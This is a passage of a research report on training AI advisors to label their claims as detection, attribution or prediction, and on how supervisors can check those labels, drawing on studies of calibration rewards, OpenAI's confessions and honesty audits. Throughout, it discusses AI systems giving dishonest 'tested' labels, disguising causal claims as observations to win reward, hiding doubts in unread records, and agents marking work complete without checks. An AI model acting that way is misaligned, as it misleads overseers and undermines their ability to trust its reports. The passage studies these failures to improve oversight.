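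Anthropic published a constitution in January 2026 that describes how its Claude models should think and behave. In it, the company asks for calibrated uncertainty and rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implication. The rule against false impressions covers underclaiming quite well, since a causal message labeled "Detection" can be technically true and still mislead. But the company doesn't ask for claim-type labels there either.

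### Proposals from outside the rules

*Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes a stricter standard called "pedantic mode". A scoring system would extract every claim that a careful reader could reasonably attribute to the model, check each against sources, and penalise any statement with a plausible false reading. The advisor would therefore be judged on what "is linked to" implies as well as on what it literally means.

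Forethought also proposes tracking how reliable public figures are by sorting their statements into factual claims, predictions and promises, and rating each kind separately. An overseer could keep the same sort of record for an AI advisor, but these categories don't separate causal claims from other factual claims. The overseer would treat "The new setting caused the rise" as a factual claim and compare it with primary sources. A false attribution could pass this check because the sources would show that the setting changed and that skipped tests rose.

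A forum post, *Designing AI factual claims for “easy verification”*, suggests that AI systems should answer with exact quotations from primary sources and separately label anything they infer, while a simpler AI system checks the transcription. One commenter objected that this works only if somebody has already written the fact down. The author agreed that people mostly want explanation and synthesis from these systems, and suggested that a system could write its explanation from the retrieved sources and then check it against them. In the skipped-tests example, the advisor could quote rows of the log to support its count. The log doesn't record why the agent skipped more tests, so the advisor's claim about the cause would be an inference, as would its April forecast.

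*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind and Google Research, includes falsifiability among the properties that a trustworthy AI agent must demonstrate. An advisor could apply this by naming the check that would refute each claim. The supervisor would then know what to do next, which they could not learn from the label "Attribution" alone.

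### Four designs

The advisor could mark the cause of the skipped tests in at least four ways:

| Design | What the supervisor would see |
|---|---|
| Choice of verb | "The new setting may have caused the rise." |
| Inline tag | "Attribution, not tested: the new setting may have caused the rise." |
| Separate sections | The same sentence under the heading "Possible causes", below a section headed "What the logs show" |
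| Structured field | A record attached to the sentence, with entries for type, evidence and confidence |

Labeling a claim through the choice of verb takes no extra space and suits ordinary prose, but it is the weakest design because readers don't reliably tell "might cause" from "associated with". Models also use such words inconsistently. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial models and compared their strengthening and weakening expressions with whether the answers were right. Results ranged from perfect use to the reverse, where a model sounded surer when it was wrong. Newer models may do better, but in research the paper cites, people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance.

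An inline tag puts the label next to the claim, where the reader needs it. In the experiments on climate reports, people understood "very likely" better when its probability range was in the same sentence than when they could look it up in a table. An inline tag can also stay with the claim when the text is copied, if the whole sentence is included. But a one-word tag needs a definition, and "Attribution" already means something else to journalists and security analysts.

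With separate sections, the advisor gives all its counts first, then possible causes, then forecasts. The supervisor can read the counts without a persuasive explanation beside them, which may matter because adding a reason made twice as many statistics students misclassify a study. But sections separate claims that depend on each other. The forecast of 85 depends on the tasks getting harder, and a supervisor who reads only the forecasts would miss that. A sentence pasted into an email also loses its section heading.

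A structured field can hold much more than a tag. For the three claims, it might look like this (the percentages are invented):

| Entry | Count | Cause | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Skipped tests rose from 40 to 70 per 1,000 runs | The new setting caused the rise | The rate will reach 85 in April |
| Type | Detection | Attribution | Prediction |
| Evidence | Logs of 2,000 runs | Both changed in the same week, but tasks also became harder | Holds if 80% of April's tasks are hard |
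| Check that could refute it | Recount the logs | Run both settings on the same tasks | Read April's logs |
| Confidence | 95% | Evidence too limited for a figure | 70% |

Software can search such records, so a company could list every untested cause from the past month or calculate how often the advisor's forecasts come true. But a busy supervisor may never open the record. The advisor could then state a cause as fact in its prose, note only in the record that the evidence is thin, and later point to the record in its defence.

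The best choice for an AI advisor is probably a structured record, with a short inline tag that software generates from it. The supervisor would see "Cause not tested" beside the sentence and could open the rest of the record. Nobody has compared these designs directly, so this recommendation is based on experiments with other kinds of wording.

### How finely to label

A note could carry one label, one per sentence or one per clause. A single label is too coarse for a note that mixes all three kinds of claim, but finer labelling gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If it labels each claim correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has an 86% chance of labelling every claim correctly in a note with three claims, and a 36% chance in a note with 20.

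Sentences often contain more than one claim. "The new setting caused skipped tests to rise from 40 to 70" includes a count and a cause. Labelling the whole sentence "Attribution" would make the count look as doubtful as the cause, while labelling it "Detection" would present the cause as an observation. The advisor should split the sentence in two so that each claim gets its own label.

A cause in a subordinate clause is easier to miss than one in the main clause. A model that labelled sentences by their main verbs would label "Because the new setting rewards speed, we expect 85 skips per 1,000 runs in April" as "Prediction" and leave the cause unlabelled. The supervisor might then wait for April's logs, see 85, and take the cause as confirmed. So the labelling rule has to apply to every claim a reader would take from the sentence, including those made in passing, as in Forethought's pedantic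 mode.

More categories would help with some cases, such as a diagnosis of what the agent is trying to do, but they would also make the people who prepare the training examples more likely to disagree. Adding detail to the evidence entry seems more useful than adding a fourth or fifth label, because it doesn't require everyone to agree on a boundary. One exception is a way to report that the cause is unknown, because without it an advisor would have to guess.

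### Would labels clutter ordinary answers?

Labeling every sentence would train people to ignore labels, including the few that matter. It would also add unwanted labels to simple answers, such as "Attribution" beside "yeast" when someone asks why bread rises. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which listeners found needless precision pedantic or socially inappropriate, and a label on every sentence would be worse.

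The usual reply is that only consequential claims need labels. A workable test is OpenAI's October 2025 rule that a model should express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. The advisor's claim about a reward setting passes this test because a supervisor may change the setting in response, but the claim about yeast does not.

Labelling just the consequential claims works only if someone other than the advisor decides which claims are consequential. Otherwise, the advisor can leave a doubtful causal claim unlabelled by treating it as minor. A supervisor who sees "Cause not tested" on two sentences may also assume that someone has tested the causes in the others.

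A company can avoid both problems by having the advisor record the type of every claim but display only some of the types. If a note contains seven detection claims, two attribution claims and one prediction, the advisor would record the type of all ten but might mark only the two attribution claims on the screen. The supervisor would know that the advisor is supposed to mark every causal claim, so an unmarked sentence would either contain no causal claim or be mislabelled. A fixed rule like this suits notes to overseers, where causal claims regularly lead to action. The objection is stronger for general chat, where users may accept no more than careful wording.

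Cost is a smaller obstacle. Forethought estimated that checking each sentence of an hour's reading for misleading rhetoric might take three million tokens (short pieces of text that a model processes), assuming five model calls per sentence and 1,000 tokens per call. At late-2025 prices, that would cost at least $1 and perhaps hundreds of dollars. On the same assumptions, checking a three-sentence note would take 15,000 tokens, which would cost half a cent if checking the hour's reading cost $1, or 50 cents if it cost $100.

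### Training a model, step by step

A developer who wanted an advisor to label claims would first need annotated examples. These could come from simulated logs in which the developer has set the true cause, so that some rises result from a reward setting, some from harder tasks and some from chance. For each claim in a note about these logs, annotators would record the kind of claim a supervisor would take it to be and the strongest kind that the evidence supports. They need both because "Attribution" is the right label even for an unsupported causal claim, and the second judgment shows whether the advisor should have made the claim.

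The developer would then fine-tune the model on these examples, adjusting it to make it more likely to produce notes and labels like the annotators'. Fine-tuning teaches the format, but when logs differ from the training examples, a model trained only this way may produce labels that merely look careful.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several notes about the same logs, a scorer rates them, and training makes the better-scoring notes more likely. The developer should keep the score for the label separate from the score for the answer. If a single score measured how useful supervisors find the note, the model would learn to choose whichever label raised that score most. That label would often be "Detection", since readers seem to rate research more highly when it is worded cautiously.

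To keep the two scores separate, the people scoring the answer should not see the label, which would otherwise affect their score. A different scorer should judge the label against the annotators' two questions. Then the model can't raise its score for the answer by distorting the label, or vice versa.

OpenAI tested a version of this idea in its work on "confessions", published in December 2025. After giving its answer, a version of GPT-5 wrote a second output that listed the instructions it was supposed to follow and whether it had followed them. OpenAI scored this confession only for honesty, and nothing the model admitted in it could lower the score for the answer. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so if it had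 broken its instructions in 20% of cases, it would have failed to admit 22% of its violations.

Training a model to write confessions is the nearest precedent for training it to label its claims, because the model describes its own output and earns a separate reward for describing it accurately. An advisor could write a similar account of its claims: "The sentence about the reward setting gives a cause. I did not compare the settings on the same tasks." However, a confession covers whether the model followed instructions, not what type of claim it made. Whether anyone can verify what a model reports about itself is a separate problem.

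### Rewards for calibrated confidence

No known experiment has trained a model to label its claims as detection, attribution or prediction. Most related experiments train models to state or estimate how likely they are to be right, so applying their results to claim types is an inference.

Damani, Puri and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), added a Brier-score term to reinforcement learning. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

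reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Ordinary training of this type rewards only c, so a model that is right 60% of the time expects 0.6 whatever confidence it states, and has no reason to admit doubt. With the extra term, it expects 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 if it states 60%, but only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 if it states 100%. In general, a model with probability p of being right does best by stating p, which earns p² on average. Since p² grows with p, the model still gains by looking for the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues found that ordinary training made calibration worse, and that their reward improved it considerably without a real loss of accuracy.

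A developer could apply this reward directly to an advisor's counts and forecasts. For claims about causes, the developer would need to get c from simulated logs or randomised tests.

Verified causes are hard to obtain, so training should need as few of them as possible. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, developed a method that needs few verified examples. They had open models answer about 560,000 factual questions 20 times each, and trained each model to estimate how often its answers agreed with one another, which required no answer key. They then corrected the estimates using 1,000 questions with known answers.

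They measured the result with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 50%. These are averages for the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Training | Questions like those in training | Other sets of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between 20 answers, no training | 73.6% | 70.2% |
| 1,000 known answers only | 73.4% | 77.3% |
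| Agreement first, then 1,000 known answers | 84.4% | 84.5% |
| Agreement first, then all 560,000 known answers | 86.5% | 85.8% |

Ni and colleagues report that using 1,000 known answers gives about 98% of the best possible result. Counting only the improvement over the 50% that guessing would score, the figure is closer to 94%, which is still impressive with under 0.2% of the answers.

On one set of questions, which required combining facts from several articles, agreement between answers scored 55.4%, hardly better than guessing. Adding 1,000 known answers across all the training sets raised this to 82.1%. The models often gave consistent answers that were wrong. An advisor that blames the reward setting in all 20 of its investigations could also be consistently wrong, since models tend to favour causes that sound familiar. So a developer shouldn't use agreement alone to decide whether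 an attribution is sound, and should spend the budget for randomised tests on cases where the advisor is consistent but might be mistaken.

The trained models also expressed their confidence as a number, not in words. Ni and colleagues added a small component that produced this number before the model answered. A claim-type label has to describe a sentence the model has already written, so learning to label claims could take a quite different number of examples.

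### Labels in words, and a reward that adds little

In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models with verbal labels instead of numbers. They had two open models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, answer each training question six times. If at least one answer was right, they counted the model as having the knowledge. If all six answers meant the same thing, they counted it as honest. This put each question into one of four states, such as "has knowledge but not honest", and they gave the model that state in words when it answered.

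Before any reinforcement learning, Llama3-8B correctly answered 72.3% of the questions it knew when it saw these descriptions, compared with 70.2% when it saw the underlying numbers. The gain was larger for Mistral-7B. Dong and colleagues think models make better use of meaningful words. This gives some support to labels like "cause not tested" over bare scores. But here the model reads labels that a second model produces by estimating the state, whereas an advisor has to write labels for a supervisor.

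Their definition of honesty would also work poorly for claims about causes. It classes a model that gives the same wrong answer six times as "no knowledge but honest", so an advisor that always blamed the reward setting would count as honest too.

The reward in *FAITH* is the sum of two parts, one for a correct answer and one for the state the question is in. Dong and colleagues argue that models learn more from this than from a reward for correctness alone. On Llama3-8B, reinforcement learning with their reward raised the share of known questions answered correctly by 1.5 percentage points, against 0.5 points for a rival method that rewarded only correctness. On Mistral-7B, their reward raised it by 0.6 points and the rival method by about 4. The second part of the reward is the same for every answer to a given question, so in principle it can't help the model learn which answer is better.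 A reward for labels should therefore change when the label changes.

### Teaching a model to stop at the evidence

A label is most useful if the model can also recognise when a claim goes beyond its evidence. Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, studied this using problems with definite right answers. In one task, a model must work out the price of a dish from statements comparing the prices of several dishes. In half of the cases, the researchers removed a statement needed for the calculation, so the correct answer became "Unknown".

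Three small open models solved almost none of the answerable cases when the calculation took more than six steps, and two of the three seldom recognised an unanswerable case, however many steps were involved. These results are weak evidence of how a leading model would perform in late 2026. The design of the task is more useful, because a developer could build similar pairs for claims about causes. One version of the logs would include a comparison of both reward settings on the same tasks, and the other would leave it out. The advisor should give a cause for the first and write "cause not established" for the second. The developer would need plenty of both, or the model could score well by always giving one answer.

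Liu and colleagues also found a way that training for this sort of restraint can fail. They used a common reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same question and rewards those that beat the group's average. If all the attempts are wrong and score the same, none beats the average, and the model learns nothing. For example, if the advisor writes eight notes, all with unsupported causes, and each scores −4, the average is also −4 and no note is rewarded over the others.

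Their remedy, ANCHOR, adds a correct worked solution to each group. If this ninth note scores 2, the average becomes −3.3. The correct note is now 5.3 points above the average and the other eight are 0.7 below, so the model learns to imitate the correct one. Liu and colleagues report that this made training stable and improved results on both answerable and unanswerable cases. Starting with easy cases also worked well, but only when the difficulty was carefully chosen. For claim-type labels, the worked solution would be a note by a person who knew the true cause, so simulated logs would be useful here too.

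### A penalty that teaches underclaiming

A developer worried about false causes might simply punish them heavily. The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from any experiment. Suppose that a supported attribution earns the advisor 2 points, an unsupported one loses 4, and retreating to "detection" earns 1. If the advisor thinks the chance that its attribution is supported is p, it expects

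2p − 4(1 − p) = 6p − 4

from claiming the cause. This is more than 1 only if p is above 5/6, or about 83%. An advisor that is 80% sure will therefore keep to detection. In 100 such cases, the supervisor would be spared 20 unsupported explanations and would miss 80 supported ones.

More generally, if a supported attribution earns g, an unsupported one loses L, and detection earns d, the advisor claims a cause only when

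p > (d + L) / (g + L)

Increasing the penalty from 4 to 10 raises the threshold from 5/6 to 11/12. A severe enough penalty would prevent nearly every causal claim, much as CalBrief's rule returned "uncertain" whenever it found a gap in the evidence.

The advisor can avoid the "Attribution" label in two ways. It can report the count without giving a cause, which is honest but less helpful. Or it can write that the new setting "is linked to" the rise, recommend restoring the old one, and label all of this "Detection". If the scorer checks only labels and verbs, both versions earn 1 point. Readers will probably prefer the second, so a model also rewarded for useful answers will learn to write it. Researchers who write "predicts" when they mean "causes" have the same incentive, and Ulmer and colleagues note that hedging generally protects speakers from blame if they are wrong.

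To remove the advantage, the scorer has to judge what the note conveys. A causal message labelled "Detection" should then be penalised at least as heavily as an unsupported attribution with the correct label. Forethought suggests penalising "hedging that hides commitments" for the same purpose. Forethought also recommends tracking who makes interesting claims, so that a reliability score doesn't reward being boring. For an advisor, that would mean counting how often it offers a cause.

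The developer could also let the advisor state a probability for the cause and score it with a Brier term. An advisor that is 80% sure could then write "Attribution, 80%, not tested" without having to meet a threshold. This works only where the developer can find out the true cause.

OpenAI's October 2025 rules would have set the balance differently from either scheme. They ranked responses from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Ranking no answer above a hedged wrong one makes sense when the answer can be looked up, but less sense in an investigation, where a wrong suggestion can still be worth testing.

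The right penalty depends on what the supervisor can do with the claim. In the scoring used earlier for the missing experiment, acting on a true claim earned 1 point and a check that always revealed the truth subtracted 0.2, so any cause with more than a 20% chance of being right was worth checking. Rewards of 2 for a supported attribution, −0.5 for an unsupported one and 0 for detection would give the advisor the same 20% threshold for naming a cause. With such a small penalty, the advisor would offer many wrong causes, which is acceptable only if the label "not tested" reliably leads the supervisor to check them.

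## Checking whether the labels are honest

Rewarding an advisor for honest labels works only if someone can recognise a dishonest one. No known study has checked whether an AI advisor labels its claim types honestly, so the evidence comes from attempts to check the wording of research papers, the answers of small language models and the work of coding agents.

A labelled claim can fail in three ways:

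- The claim is false. The advisor writes "Attribution: the new setting caused the rise", but the setting had no effect. The label is still correct.
- The label is mistaken. The advisor writes "Detection: the new setting is driving up skipped tests", having classified the sentence by its mention of a rise. The label is wrong even if the setting did cause the rise.
- The label is dishonest. The advisor has good grounds to believe that nobody compared the two settings, but writes "Attribution, tested" because supervisors accept tested claims more readily.

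A developer would respond to false claims by improving the advisor's investigations, and to mistaken labels by improving the labelling rules or training examples. If the labels were dishonest, the developer would look for the reward that encouraged them. A dishonest label can also accompany a true claim, for example if the setting did cause the rise but the advisor only guessed this, and checking whether claims are true would never reveal that dishonesty.

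Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II*, separate honesty from accuracy in a similar way. They asked 14 models 3,000 questions that the models should not have been able to answer, or probably couldn't, such as questions about invented people or about figures missing from a supplied document. For most of these questions, a confident answer shows overreach, and readers can see this without looking inside the model. Overall honesty scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, although nearly all the models were good at finding information that a document did contain.

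A developer could adapt this test by deleting the comparison of the two settings from the logs and checking whether the advisor still writes "tested". If it does, the label has no basis. The test would not show whether the advisor was lying or had misjudged its evidence, because either would produce the same note.

### A check for each kind of claim

Engineers can check a detection claim by recalculating it from the data. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that reports an improvement of 4.2 percentage points when its experiment log shows a smaller one or none. A program extracts both numbers, compares them and marks the claim "unsupported". The same program could recount skipped tests every night with very little computing. The program would repeat any error in the logs, so engineers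 should also rerun a few of the original jobs.

An attribution claim needs an intervention, or a comparison that removes confounders. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with research on why language models refuse some requests. Activity in one layer of a model may predict refusals without causing them, because an earlier layer affects both. Researchers can test this by changing the activity and seeing whether refusals change. If they do, this shows only that changing the layer's activity is one way to change refusals. The model might refuse just as often through another mechanism if that layer were switched off.

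The checker therefore has to compare the exact claim with what the experiment measured. If the agent skips more tests under the new setting on identical tasks, that supports "the setting increases skipping". It doesn't show that the setting was the only cause of the rise in March, or even the main one.

Nobody can score the April forecast until April, but a supervisor can check earlier whether the advisor's forecasts are consistent with each other. Suppose the advisor gives a 70% chance that the rate will reach at least 85 skips per 1,000 runs and, in a separate session, a 50% chance that it will stay below 85. These probabilities add up to 120%, but they should add up to 100%. The table shows the sum of the two forecasts' Brier scores, where lower is better, alongside the sum for a pair that adds up to 100%.

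| Forecasts (reaches 85, stays below) | Total score if it reaches 85 | Total score if it stays below |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The consistent pair scores better whatever happens, so the supervisor knows before April that the original forecasts need work. The supervisor can also check a forecast against its conditions. If the advisor gives the project an 80% chance of continuing, and the rate a 75% chance of reaching 85 if it does and 5% if it doesn't, the overall chance should be

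0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.61

A headline forecast of 70% doesn't fit these numbers. The advisor should answer the questions in separate sessions, because seeing them together would let it make the answers match without improving any of them. An advisor that answers 50% to every question and its opposite would also pass the first test without telling the supervisor anything. The supervisor can use consistency checks to find bad forecasts, but needs the April logs to confirm that a forecast was good.

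### An audit of wording against method

Checking a label means comparing what a sentence conveys with what the evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues tried this in a pilot audit of interpretability papers, which study what happens inside AI models. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers and could score 185. They rated each of these twice on Pearl's ladder of causation, once for the method behind the claim and once for its wording.

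| Level | Example of a method | Examples of wording |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Training a classifier to read a concept from the model's activity | "correlates with", "is decodable from" |
| Intervention | Switching off a component and measuring the effect | "causally affects", "mediates" |
| Counterfactual | Showing that a component is necessary | "encodes", "represents", "the circuit" |

The wording was too strong if its level was higher than the method's:

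| Difference | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 46.5% |
| Wording one level too strong | 76 | 41.1% |
| Wording two levels too strong | 23 | 12.4% |

The wording of 53.5% of claims was stronger than the method allows (95% interval about 44% to 63%). In 12 of these 99 claims, the only overly strong wording was a conventional phrase such as "the circuit", which may mean only "the circuit we found". Stricter coding, which doesn't count those 12, gives 47%. The rate was about 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere in the papers, so a lack of space in abstracts doesn't explain the strong wording.

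These figures depend heavily on what a few verbs mean. The audit placed every method at the level of association or intervention, so any claim that used "encodes" or "represents" counted as too strong. Joshi and colleagues' scoring instructions put "encodes" at the counterfactual level, but their checklist for researchers puts "X encodes Y" under association. If a researcher trained a classifier and wrote "encodes", the claim would pass the checklist but count as two levels too high in the audit. The audit also scored hedged claims such as "may encode" at full strength. Joshi and colleagues stress that the audit measures how readers could take the wording and isn't evidence that the findings are wrong.

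### Can language models do the checking?

The language model Claude Opus 4.5 scored the claims in the audit. People defined the levels and reviewed some of the work. Joshi and colleagues then gave the same claims and instructions to seven models, including Opus 4.5, and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| What the models judged | Alpha | 95% interval | All seven agreed |
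|---|---|---|---|
| Level of the method | 0.66 | 0.53–0.77 | 69.9% of claims |
| Level of the wording | 0.56 | 0.48–0.62 | 34.4% of claims |

Joshi and colleagues decided in advance that 0.6 would count as substantial agreement, and the judgments of wording fell below that threshold. The two intervals overlap, so the size of the difference is somewhat uncertain. Still, an automated checker will probably answer "Did anyone run both settings on the same tasks?" more consistently than "How causal does this sentence sound?"

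Claim-type labels could make the checker's job easier. If the advisor labels a sentence as an attribution, the checker can compare that label with the method without interpreting the verb. But if the advisor labels a causal message "Detection", the message will pass unless the checker also judges what the sentence conveys, and the models agreed less on that judgment.

The checker's setup also affects how many bad labels it finds. Opus 4.5 found overly strong wording in 53.5% of claims when it worked interactively, with search tools and human oversight, but in 41.9% when it followed a single fixed prompt. If a company changed its checker's setup, the measured rate of bad labels could therefore fall by about 12 points even though the advisor had not changed.

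The seven models could agree and still be wrong, because they learned from overlapping collections of text, including interpretability papers, and may share the same misreadings. If those papers habitually use "encodes" for a mere association, all seven could fail to flag the word even though a newcomer would take it as a claim about how a model works. People settled the correct levels for only about 25 claims. To validate a label-checker, a developer would need many more human judgments, preferably from supervisors asked what they would do after reading each sentence.

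The checklist at the end of the audit is useful even without an automated checker. It has seven items, here applied to the claim that the new setting caused the rise:

| Item | Answer for the skipped tests |
|---|---|
| What am I measuring? | Skips per 1,000 runs, before and after 3 March |
| What level of evidence does my method provide? | Association |
| What level does my claim require? | Intervention |
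| Is the evidence at least as strong as the claim? | No, so test both settings or weaken the claim |
| Which alternatives have I not ruled out? | Harder tasks, faulty logging |
| What did I vary to test robustness? | Nothing yet |
| Where does the result apply, and not beyond? | This agent, on these projects |

An advisor could fill this in before choosing a label. A supervisor would know from the fifth answer alone to look at the tasks.

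### Other tools for checking text

Another way to check the labels is to use software that detects exaggeration. Wright (2022), in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, argues that true-or-false verdicts miss subtle changes to findings in science journalism. Wright proposes identifying two texts that describe the same finding and measuring how the information changes between them, and applies this to press releases about health research. For an AI advisor, the two texts could be its working notes and its final report. If the notes read "skips were more common under the new setting" and the report reads "the new setting increased skips", the program should flag the change. It would miss an error that was already in the notes.

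Finding which claims come with any support is a separate problem. In *FACTAPPEAL*, Mor-Lan, Sheafer and Shenhav (2026) marked each factual statement in 3,226 sentences from English-language news, noting whether it cites a source and whether that source is an expert, a witness, a document or something else. The best model they trained, Gemma 2 9B, averaged 0.73 out of 1 across 18 kinds of mark. Such a tool could list the claims in an advisor's note that cite no source. But it would accept "According to the configuration record, the new setting caused the rise" even if the record doesn't support the claim, because the sentence names a source.

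Any such checker will raise false alarms. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 sentences labelled "Detection" actually convey a causal claim. A checker that catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950 will raise 135 flags, of which only 40 are correct. Such flags are useful for choosing which sentences a person reads, but too unreliable for penalising the advisor automatically.

### What a supervisor can't learn from text alone

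*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) presents two impossibility results for a supervisor who sees only a model's text. If these results applied to every AI advisor, a supervisor could not train or verify honest labels by reading the advisor's text, however carefully.

The first result concerns a model that answers from the question alone. Suppose someone asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. In one possible world the study exists, and an honest model should report its conclusion. In another it doesn't, and an honest model should decline to answer. The model receives the same question in both worlds, so its probability of giving each response must be the same. If honesty means responding correctly with probability at least 1 − ε in each world, then

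P(correct answer) + P(declining) ≥ 2(1 − ε)

The right side is greater than 1 whenever ε is below 0.5. The probabilities of two different responses can't add up to more than 1, so no model can then meet the standard in both worlds. With an allowed error of 10%, for example, the two probabilities would have to total at least 180%.

The mathematics is sound, but an advisor that reads logs can respond differently when the logs differ. Mason and Anand say the result also covers models that retrieve documents. Their proof doesn't support this, because they assume that the response depends only on the question. They later accept that a model with documents could behave differently in the two worlds.

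Their definition of honesty also depends on the state of the world, but a label can be honest if it accurately describes the evidence. For example, if the same logs could come from a world where the setting caused the rise or from one where it didn't, "cause not tested" is an honest label in both.

The second result is about training, and allows the model to read documents. A supervisor can check a response only if the check costs no more than a budget B. Now take a plausible response that would be right in one world and made up in another, and suppose that checking it costs more than B in both. The proof then has three steps:

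1. The supervisor sees the same question, the same response and no check result in both worlds.
2. The supervisor therefore gives the same reward, on average, in both.
3. Training adjusts the model in the same way, so the model gets no signal to give the response in one world and withhold it in the other.

This describes attribution claims well. If nobody compares the two settings, the advisor earns the same reward for saying "the new setting caused the rise" whether it is true or false. The advisor also earns the same reward for a false "tested" label as for a true one if the supervisor never looks for the test.

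However, the proof doesn't fully support the conclusion that the model can't learn honesty, because the model also learns from other cases. A developer could train it on simulated logs that take little effort to check, and it might then behave honestly where checking takes much more. Mason and Anand's computer-checked proof covers only the identical adjustments, and they acknowledge that the step to "cannot learn" is informal. They also limit the result to supervision during use, when checks must be quick, and exclude training data that people had more time to prepare. Experiments are needed to find out whether honesty learned on easily checked cases carries over to the others.

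The fixed budget is another strong assumption. A company that can't test every cause can still test a few at random. Suppose a false "tested" label earns the advisor 1 extra point when nobody checks, and the company checks 5% of such labels. Lying loses points on average if the penalty P satisfies

0.05 × P > 0.95 × 1

so P must be more than 19 points. Random checks can therefore discourage lying even when most labels go unchecked, provided that the checks are accurate. With a penalty this large, a few wrongful accusations could teach the advisor to avoid the word "tested" even when it is true.

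Mason and Anand also prove that adding more judges doesn't help if each sees only the previous judge's output, because none of them gains any information. A second AI system that reads only the advisor's note and a first reviewer's verdict can't discover that a test never happened. The proof doesn't apply to a reviewer that opens the logs and can see that the test is missing.

With a claim-type label such as "Attribution, tested", a careful reader can check "Attribution" from the labeled sentence, because it describes what the sentence conveys, but checking "tested" requires other evidence, because it describes an event outside the text.

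### Using the model's uncertainty to choose what to check

Mason and Anand's proposed remedy is to show supervisors how uncertain the model was about each token as it wrote. For each token they calculate the entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability the model gave to each possible next token. (They don't specify the base of the logarithm, and base 2 gives the answer in bits.) If the model was certain of the next token, the entropy is 0. If it gave two tokens a 50% chance each, the entropy is 1 bit.

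They put 200 questions, half of them unanswerable, to four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They used either the length of an answer or its entropy to choose which answers to check, and replaced any fabrication they found with a refusal. The last column below is a calculation for comparison, which assumes that checks on randomly chosen answers fix every error they find.

| Share of answers checked | Chosen by length | Chosen by entropy | Chosen at random |
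|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% correct | 75.8% correct | 75.8% correct |
| 10% | 79.2% | 81.7% | 78.2% |
| 20% | 82.8% | 86.7% | 80.6% |
| 30% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 83.1% |

Entropy was a better guide than length at every budget, by 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points. The models' stated confidence did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The models tended to report more confidence when they were wrong. Entropy scored 0.757 at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones, which is not quite the same as separating true answers from false ones.

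The models are small by the standards of late 2026, though entropy was also somewhat useful in five others with up to 671 billion parameters. More seriously, the paper contradicts itself, with one figure caption describing plausible fabrications as high in entropy and another describing fabricated answers as lower. Mason and Anand report that invented citations had lower entropy than real ones, so they added a separate check that the cited source exists. With that addition, accuracy reached 91.8% when they checked 30% of answers.

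Entropy measures the uncertainty in a model's choice of next words, so it may not help much with checking labels. Models tend to name familiar causes, so an advisor might write "the new setting caused the rise" with very little uncertainty. Entropy could help a supervisor choose which claims to examine first, but nobody has tested whether it picks out wrong claim-type labels. Many providers of leading models also don't release the probabilities needed to calculate it.

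### Linking each claim to a record

A supervisor can check labels more directly by requiring every claim to point to a record that software can inspect. Yin and colleagues propose storing the claim, its evidence and the result of any verification as separate records. A reviewer could then list every claim with no evidence, or every claim whose number differs from the log, without reading thousands of entries. If new evidence contradicts a claim, the old claim stays in the log next to the new result, so the company can later calculate how often each kind of label was wrong.

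They also distinguish where a statement came from from what supports it, so a link to the configuration record would not be enough for the label "Attribution, tested". Software should require a link to the record of an experiment that varied the setting and kept the tasks comparable. The testing system has to create that record, because a dishonest advisor that can write it can invent the experiment as well as the label.

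Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, built a log for coding agents that separates an agent's claim to have finished from proof that the work succeeded. A task counts as verified only if a check passed after the last edit and used the files the agent changed, so any later edit removes the verified status. The same rule would suit causal labels. If engineers retrain the coding agent in April, a March comparison of the two settings may no longer hold, and the label should revert from "tested" to "not tested" until someone repeats the comparison.

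Each log entry includes a short code, called a hash, computed from that entry and the previous entry's code. If someone changes an entry, the codes from that point on no longer match, which reveals the tampering. This protects an entry only after the system has written it, and it can't show that a recorded test was a good one. Anyone who controls the whole log could also change an entry and recompute the codes without being detected, unless someone else has a copy of the latest code.

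Khan and K S ran the system on 45 sessions of Khan's own development work. After correcting for classifier errors, they estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended with no independent check after the last edit (95% interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Agents marked 322 to-do items complete after editing code for them, and 186 of these (58%) had no check between the edit and the mark. The rates may not apply elsewhere, because all the sessions came from one developer, who also audited the classifications.

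The first version of the classifier overestimated the share of unchecked episodes at 42.1% because it missed informal checks, such as running the changed program. Formal tests made up only 4.5% of agents' checks. A label-checker that accepted only randomised tests could similarly reject a sound attribution based on something like replaying the same 50 tasks under both settings.

### Looking inside the model

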